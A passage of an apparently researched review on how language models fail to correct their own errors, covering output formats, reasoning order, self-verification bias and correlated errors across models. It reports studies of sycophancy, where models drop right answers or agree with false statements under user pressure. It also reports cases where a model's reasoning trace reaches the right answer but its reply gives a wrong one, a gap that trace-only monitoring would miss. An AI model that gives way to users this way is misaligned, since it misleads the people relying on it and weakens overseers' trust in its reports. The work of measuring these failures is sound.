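Diffusion models fill in many positions at once, so placing the reasoning before the answer on the page may not make the model reason first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that such a model can finalize its answer before finishing the reasoning above it. When the layout had a marked place for the answer, delaying when the model filled it improved accuracy in all three models tested.

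The effect of order also differs between models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text and found LLaVA much more sensitive to order than another model. Asking for the explanation first also made it harder for a program to extract the answer. An evaluator who counts replies the program can't read as wrong could underestimate the benefit of explaining first.

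### Answers written for a program

Programs that use a language model often need its reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which arranges data in labelled fields. In principle, the format should change only how the answer looks. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this in *The Format Tax* (2026) by comparing ten models' free-text answers to questions in mathematics, science and logic with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

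When the prompt only asked for a format, the six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues also enforced the format with software that blocks any token that would break it, but this added little to the loss.

Of the answers that were right in free text, 24.1% became wrong when the answer had to follow a format, but average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%. If both figures cover the same answers, about 15% of all answers went from right to wrong and about 11% went from wrong to right. Much of this change could be chance, particularly on the multiple-choice questions, so the 24.1% is not an estimate of masked errors.

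The loss seems to come mainly from disrupted reasoning. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and right answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. The formats lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 5 to 11 points on the three subjects when it had no reasoning trace, but did not lower its scores when it had one. Letting a model answer in free text and convert its answer in a second step also recovered most of the loss.

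A format can even help if it makes a model reason before answering. On a set of logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text replies by filling in a table of answers before working through the clues. The JSON format had a separate field for reasoning, and the model's accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher with that format.

Three of the newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem.

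In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used harder mathematics problems and longer formatting instructions. The model had to fill in separate fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps and the answer. The table shows average accuracy over three runs of 100 problems.

| Model | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
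| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's large loss came from replies that hit the length limit, which cut the reasoning short, so it may not contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini, however, still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled its length limit.

Fan attributes these results to "spare capacity", meaning that a model near its limits can't reason and follow a format at the same time. That explanation is hard to test because Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, but the format affected them very differently. The accuracy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also fell on AIME problems, from 96.2% to 91.0%, though the difference is only seven problems out of 133.

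Programs can also make a model call a function and submit its answer by filling in the function's inputs. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to do this, the model wrote no working first and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. At least 50 of the 60 problems it solved in free text therefore depended on written working. When Fan required valid JSON but no particular fields, accuracy was 51%.

This is the closest measurement to what happens when a program acts on the first answer. A program might also let the model write a full reply but read only the first "yes" or "no". In the calendar case, it would have taken "no" from replies that ended with "yes". An evaluator can estimate such a program's error rate by scoring the first answers in replies already collected. The same score applies to people who stop reading at the first answer, but only a study of readers could show how many do.

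### Changing the question

Rewording a question can remove the correction even when the model has as much room as before. For example, Llama 3.1 8B retracted far fewer of its wrong answers when a question ended with "Just name one" than when it began with "Can you name". Rewording can also bring out a new error. When Arcuschin and colleagues reversed a question about two places, Gemini 2.5 Flash began to answer wrongly.

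Users often reveal what they believe when they ask a question. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested how this affects accuracy, using questions such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Adding a wrong belief raised the error rate both for ordinary models and for versions trained to sound warmer. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary ones. A company could therefore bring back errors by changing a model's tone, and a test with neutral questions would show only part of the increase.

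Such effects may be small where the right answer is widely known. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, rejected all eleven myths under two framings, one of which presented the user as a convinced believer.

Translation is a bigger change than rewording because it alters the tokens the model receives as well as the phrasing. In Dang and colleagues' letter-counting tests, distant guesses were associated with longer traces in both Chinese and English, but that result doesn't show how often the answers were wrong.

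### When the user keeps disagreeing

The conditions so far give the model less room to correct itself or change the question. Li, Krishnan and Padman changed neither and added pressure from the user. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), they asked a question and then disputed the model's answer eight times in the same conversation, repeating the question each time. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert and two suggestions of a wrong answer, but none gave evidence.

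The main model was Qwen3-32B, tested with reasoning on and off. On MT-Consistency, a set of general-knowledge questions, it changed a right answer to a wrong one in 12.0% of cases with reasoning and 30.1% without. On MMLU-Pro, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%. Reasoning therefore prevented many of these changes, and someone who tested the model only with reasoning on would underestimate how easily it changes right answers under pressure with reasoning off.

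Li and colleagues then used a language model to identify the answer each trace reached when the model's reply first changed. With reasoning on, the trace still reached the right answer in about half of the cases. In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsil tissue is found. The trace went through the options again and reached the correct answer, C, but the reply gave D.

GPT-4o checked 100 of these traces and agreed with the first judge on 86. It found no clear conclusion in 13, so some traces were less conclusive than the label suggests.

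With reasoning off, the working still reached the right answer in only 13% to 15% of the changes. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the split between trace and answer, but the counts implied by their percentages support a more limited conclusion.

| Questions | Reasoning | Working still right | Working wrong or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 34 | 33 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 23 | 156 |
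| MMLU-Pro | On | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 12 | 70 |

Switching reasoning on removed most of the cases where the working had also gone wrong. Cases with right working became somewhat more common, but their share rose mainly because there were far fewer of the others. (With reasoning off there is no separate trace, so the judge presumably read whatever explanation the reply contained.)

The results for other models rest on even fewer cases. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, had correct working in 9 of its 17 changes on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its working in the reply itself, had correct working in 2 of 9.

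Li and colleagues also looked at the probability of each answer letter just before Qwen3-32B wrote its answer. In 84% of 80 cases where the trace was right and the answer wrong, the right letter was the most probable one. Its average probability was 82%. They argue that something overrides the right letter while the model writes the reply. Some of these cases could be due to chance, because random sampling still picks a different letter about one time in five when the right one has a probability of 82%. But the cases were most common after the user had named a particular wrong answer, which chance alone would not explain.

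Generating the answer again to match the trace did harm in 56% of the cases where the researchers applied it on MT-Consistency and helped in 13%. They explain that a trace written under pressure contains both the user's wrong suggestion and the right option, so the new answer may use either.

This failure is the reverse of a silent correction, because the written working is right but the answer is wrong. Someone monitoring only the trace would miss it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which models give in to a user's objection but often identify the right answer when asked to judge the two conflicting responses.

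A University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* tested models over much longer conversations. The university's own account, Kelley's *Study*, lists seven models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). All of them are old by late 2026, and Inc. Russia reports the researchers' warning that the tested versions may be out of date.

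*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of them at first and with 18 by the last repetition. Over all 5,000 replies, it agreed 12.3% of the time, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates may be slightly high, because a reply that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood also counted as agreement.

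GPT-3.5 went back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement in 34 of the 100 conversations, according to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*. Models also accepted statements on obscure topics about 1.4 times as often as the others. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the agreements.

In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models in 33 increasingly forceful prompts. Most models agreed less often than under plain repetition, and GPT-3.5's agreement rate fell to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often replied sarcastically. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that the people classifying the replies disagreed most about this model's.

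The third experiment comes closest to a test for masked errors, but it adds a chance to correct, while the usual test removes one. The researchers showed each model its own replies accepting false statements, this time in a new conversation. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of these errors, so their errors depended on the conversation. GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%, so most of its errors remained even without the pressure of the original conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

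### Missing computation or a stored error

A model that gets a question wrong without reasoning may not have had the chance to work it out. Someone who has to multiply two large numbers at a glance will probably be wrong too, without holding any false belief about them. If so, the test for masked errors would mostly measure how hard the questions are rather than whether the model has hidden faults.

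The objection has some force, because removing the trace takes away more than the chance to correct. One can split the increase in errors at the first complete answer:

$$e_{\text{direct}} - e_{\text{final}} = (e_{\text{direct}} - e_{\text{first}}) + (e_{\text{first}} - e_{\text{final}})$$

The first difference reflects the work leading up to a complete answer, including any mistakes the model fixes along the way. The second reflects what the model gains by revising that answer.

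On AIME 2024, nearly all of the difference between DeepSeek-R1's direct and final accuracy arises before its first complete answer. Its most common direct answer was right for one problem out of 30, whereas Kang and colleagues found its first complete answers right 89.6% of the time and its final ones 90.0%. These figures come from separate studies with different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it puts about 86 points of the difference before the first complete answer and less than half a point after it.

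But missing computation doesn't rule out a systematic error. Guesses can be consistently wrong in the same way, and a better check is whether the same wrong answer recurs. If $q_k$ is the share of a question's wrong answers that give the value $k$, the chance that two of them, picked at random with replacement, match is

$$R = \sum_k q_k^2$$

In the invented letter-counting example, the right answer is 3, and the 64 direct answers include 8 ones and 40 twos. These 48 wrong answers give $R = (40/48)^2 + (8/48)^2 = 0.72$. Random guessing among the four wrong numbers from 1 to 5 would give 0.25, and random guessing among the wrong answers on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, would give about 0.001.

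However, models don't guess blindly. A model that answered "two" to every letter-counting question would also have a high $R$, so the evaluator should check how often wrong answers to different questions match. If wrong answers match much more often within a question than between questions, the error is tied to that question. If they match often in both cases, the model has a default guess, which is a different kind of systematic error. Repeating the test with other wordings then shows whether the wrong answer depends on a particular phrase.

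Letter-counting errors look systematic by this standard. Dang and colleagues could predict the model's most common direct answer from its activations on the question, and they collected 100 questions on which the model usually guessed 2 when the count was 3. A default guess of 2 might explain part of this. But when they trained a model on false statements about particular words, they showed that a model can also store a wrong count for one word and sometimes still give that count after reasoning.

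For competition mathematics, the evidence points towards missing computation. Testing this requires counting how many guesses match, because very different sets of guesses can have the same accuracy and the same average distance from the reasoned answer. If the reasoned answer is 211, then 64 guesses of 20 and 64 guesses spread evenly between 0 and 40 are all wrong, with an average distance of 191. The first set would suggest that something in the model favours 20, and the second that the model only roughly estimates the size of the answer.

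A wrong answer does the user the same immediate harm whether the model lacked room to calculate or had learned the wrong answer, but the remedies differ. Giving the model room to reason should fix most errors caused by missing computation. A learned wrong answer may still interfere with the reasoning, so developers may need to change what the model has learned.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can look for masked errors in five steps:

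1. Run the normal test several times per question, and score both the first complete answer and the final one. The repeated runs also show how often answers change by chance.
2. Run the same questions with reasoning switched off. If the software allows it, also stop the trace at the first complete answer, to separate revision from the work before it.
3. Vary the wording, the order of answer and explanation, and the output format, one at a time. Include the formats that real programs will use, and count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones.
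4. Compare the results question by question, and count changes in both directions. Where right answers become wrong, check whether the same wrong answer recurs across samples and wordings.
5. Report the error rate under each condition, its gap from the normal test and, if usage records allow, an average weighted by how often each condition occurs.

For example, suppose 5% of final answers, 12% of first answers and 40% of answers without reasoning are wrong. Suppose also that a user reads the final answer in 70% of uses, a program takes the first answer in 10%, and reasoning is switched off in 20%. The weighted error rate is then $0.70 \times 5\% + 0.10 \times 12\% + 0.20 \times 40\% = 12.7\%$. Use without reasoning accounts for 8 of those 12.7 points, so a developer would do best to reduce errors there first.

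## Which errors does self-correction fail to catch?

According to the shared-cause argument, self-correction removes mostly random slips and leaves mostly systematic errors. A model that has added two numbers wrongly will probably catch the mistake when it adds them again. But if it learned a false fact in training, it may use that fact both to write the answer and to check it, and so miss the error.

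Suppose a model makes 40 errors on a test. Thirty are slips, which review catches 90% of the time, and ten come from misconceptions, which review catches 10% of the time. One review would leave three slips and nine errors from misconceptions. If the same rates applied again, a second review would leave almost no slips but about eight errors from misconceptions.

| | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
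|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Misconceptions | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| All errors | 40 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Share due to misconceptions | 25% | 75% | 96% |

The first review removes 70% of the errors and creates no new ones, so the model is better for it. What changes is the mix. If $m$ is the share of errors due to misconceptions, and review catches a share $c_m$ of those and $c_s$ of the slips, the share of misconceptions afterwards is

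$$m' = \frac{m(1-c_m)}{m(1-c_m) + (1-m)(1-c_s)}$$

This is higher than $m$ whenever $c_m < c_s$. The rates in the example are invented, so the argument depends on whether real models are this much worse at catching their misconceptions.

### Do models approve their own mistakes?

If a model's answer and its verdict on that answer have a common cause, the model should accept its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When judging their own answers in a new conversation, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones.

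Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for differences in how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing its errors were. All six models still favoured their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts 60% of comparable errors from others would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 93% at the highest.

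A model might simply prefer answers that sound like its own. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Part of that figure may come from yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers match. The models may also have been unable to see the relevant detail in the image, rather than holding a false belief, but in either case a second attempt has the same weakness as the first.

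In another experiment, the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start ended up wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

A different check worked better. The model named a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then looked for that detail in the image with both answers hidden. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors when the check is a different task from the original question, much as models could check a logical formula without solving it again.

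Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text-only tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured how much a reviewer helps when a model keeps producing answers until the reviewer accepts one:

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - \Pr(\text{right})$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 7 points. Measured gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, and largest when the reviewer came from a different family of models. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family.

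Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from reviewing their work because they have already checked it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation is compatible with the shared-cause argument. In the invented example, the first review removes 70% of the errors, but the second removes only 30% of the remaining errors because most of those are misconceptions.

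Training may reduce these weaknesses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much better at finding and correcting their own errors after training in verification. But the overall improvement could come entirely from correcting more slips, so it's unclear whether such training helps with misconceptions.

### The same kind of mistake again

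Models also tend to repeat a mistake after being told they have failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

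The models were not allowed to copy questions from existing versions of the test. In half of the sessions they had to invent questions, and in the other half they had to find suitable trick questions elsewhere. Three language models graded the results, and only 59 of 256 questions passed. The researchers then told each model which questions had failed, had it explain why they failed and write itself advice, and let it try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

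Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before, for example by copying an existing question again. That is about 11 percentage points above the 74.7% expected by chance, which is high because a few kinds of failure were very common. Retrying without any advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the improvement may have come from having another attempt.

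An error by the model o4-mini closely fits the shared-cause argument. The model proposed a riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was well known but not part of the test, although it is. On the retry, the model proposed the same riddle for the same reason. However, Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's questions when asked, so o4-mini may have failed to use what it knew rather than held a false belief.

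Reasoning models did no better than the others, but it is unclear whether they did worse. The main analysis gives them a smaller average gain, 3.6 points against 11.1, while the separate results for each model imply a gain of about 22 points for both groups.

### Errors without doubt

Reviewing every answer takes a lot of compute, so a system might review only those the model seems unsure about. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiments, asking a model to reconsider helped more on uncertain reasoning traces. But such a system would never review errors the model made confidently.

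In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and kept only questions that a model consistently got right. They put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors scored above the threshold, so a system that reviewed only answers below it would have missed those errors. A higher threshold would catch more of them but also send more right answers to review.

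The confident errors weren't just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of confident errors from two settings, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors in the two settings had a similarity of 27%, compared with under 4% for random samples of the model's errors of the same size. The same questions therefore tended to produce confident errors in both settings.

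By design, these errors were not misconceptions, since the model could give the right answer under normal conditions. The 10% to 40% is a share of these errors, not of all errors. Still, it means that a review triggered by uncertainty can miss errors the model has the knowledge to repair. A review triggered by the internal error signals that Kumaran and colleagues found, rather than by token probability, might miss fewer.

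### From noticing an error to repairing it

To correct an error, a model may need to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested these abilities separately in three models, all old by late 2026, on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K. The location hints in the table were the model's own guesses about where the error was.

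| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected, probably because solving a problem again can fix an error the model didn't detect. GPT-3.5's detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Li reports that hints about an error's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek repaired more errors with a hint (eight) than without one (five).

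Li proposes from these results that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. In this hypothesis, a weak model often makes mistakes in calculations that it can easily redo, while a strong model's remaining errors come mostly from misunderstanding the problem. This resembles the shared-cause argument.

The data give the hypothesis little support. DeepSeek repaired only 5 of 30 errors, but if it had the same repair rate as the other two models combined, it would still repair five or fewer about 12% of the time. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek labelled 44% of its errors as misunderstandings of the problem, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as miscalculations. These labels may cover only some of the errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%, while four, three and two out of nine would give all three percentages.

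Claude 3 Haiku's results count against the hypothesis. It labeled 63% of its own errors as misunderstandings or faulty logic, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, yet it corrected slightly more of its errors. Wrong reference answers could also make a strong model look unable to correct itself, because they would make up a larger share of its few recorded errors.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, examined what happens between noticing a problem and repairing it in eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The models solved 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures, the shapes of characters and their arrangement. Guo and colleagues divided each trace into stages and scored the model's state at each one:

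$$Q = \frac{q_A + q_E + q_V}{3}$$

Here $q_A$ is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 otherwise, $q_E$ measures how many of the necessary clues the model has used, and $q_V$ measures how well those clues support its answer. A model can therefore improve its state without reaching the right answer.

Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces in which the model explicitly noticed a conflict had no effective revision afterwards. Models also abandoned some of the better states they found. GPT-5.5 failed to adopt 7.7% of them, and Doubao 2.1 Pro failed to adopt 60.2%. The models should be compared with caution because their visible traces differ greatly in length, averaging about 150 characters for GPT-5.5 and over 19,000 for Kimi K3.

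One possible cause is that the earlier reasoning leads the model to keep its wrong answer. Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models at points where the models had identified a conflict but still had a wrong answer. The models then continued with either all their earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
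|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models changed their wrong answers much more often, but the new answers were usually wrong too, because the models still lacked what they needed to solve the puzzles. They also made more errors on puzzles they had previously answered correctly.

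Qwen 3.7 Plus also sometimes failed to choose the right answer after finding it. When it made three separate attempts at each of 60 puzzles without the earlier reasoning, at least one attempt was right for 16 puzzles, but the model chose the right answer for only 10 of them.

On the puzzles, the more accurate of the eleven models tended to correct a larger share of their wrong first answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.57. Li's hypothesis predicts the opposite, although with so few models the correlation could be due to chance.

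### What outside evidence adds

Evidence from outside the model can keep the original error from affecting the verdict. If a model is wrong about what a command does, it may approve its own program, but running the program will show the real result. This helps only if the run executes the faulty code. When the same model writes the tests, it can build one misunderstanding of the task into both the program and the tests, and the program will pass.

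A search can find a document that contradicts a model's misconception, but the misconception can also affect what the model searches for and whether it accepts the results.

Weatherhead and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that many reported gains from reflection depend on outside signals such as tests, retrieved documents or messages that flag an error. Similarly, Reflexion did badly on school-level word problems in CorrectBench without the tools it was designed for. Guo and colleagues came close to measuring the value of evidence directly by giving three models a list of facts about what each puzzle's picture showed. Accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, but search results are often not as relevant or ready to use as those facts were.

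A second model can also provide evidence, but it may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

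Suppose the second model answers each question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. The share of errors that gets through is

$$\Pr(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If a second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, checking one against the other misses 30% of the first model's errors. If the second model's wrong answers were random choices among three wrong options, it would miss 17%. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced the answer key with one model's answers. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones.

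Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong options are tempting to almost any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this in a comparison of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share $O$ of the cases where at least one was wrong. They then estimated the share $E$ to expect from the two models' error rates and from how often other models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. Their measure of excess overlap is

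$$\kappa = \frac{O - E}{1 - E}$$

Tieman and Markou looked for the pairs of models that overlap least by compressing each pair's replies to 100 unrelated prompts together. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed this way. $\kappa$ averaged 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a reviewer whose writing has different patterns might therefore halve the excess overlap, but would not remove it. Similarity in meaning between the replies made almost no difference.

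This adjustment may hide part of the practical problem. If nearly all models choose the same wrong option, $E$ is high and the agreement counts as expected, but a second model would still approve the error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions from MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one question they all gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of these could be errors in the answer key, but for the rest, having another of these models review the answer would have helped little.

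### Trying to repair errors from the inside

Models make some errors even though a probe can read the relevant information from their activations. In principle, researchers could repair these errors by changing the activations, without outside evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to flag only 65 of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

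The table shows the best main result for each of the four methods tried. One method was used on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through thousands of named concepts.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
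| Shifting activations at a layer chosen with the logit lens | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering from missed towards detected hazards | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards but made the model miss 29 hazards it had previously detected, so the corrections from the first method probably had little to do with hazards. The last method worked best but left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues tested it on the same cases they had used to calculate the steering direction, so it might do worse on new ones.

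These figures probably overstate the gap between what Qwen represented and what it wrote. A program searched the replies for certain keywords and missed many warnings that were worded differently. With a better program, the detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, which means Qwen had flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

The probe may also have been detecting who wrote each case, which is easier than recognising danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

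Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an alarm that sends cases to a person, which would avoid the need to repair the model's answer. Before relying on the alarm, a clinic would need to test it on real messages alone, and this dataset contained only 12 hazardous real messages.
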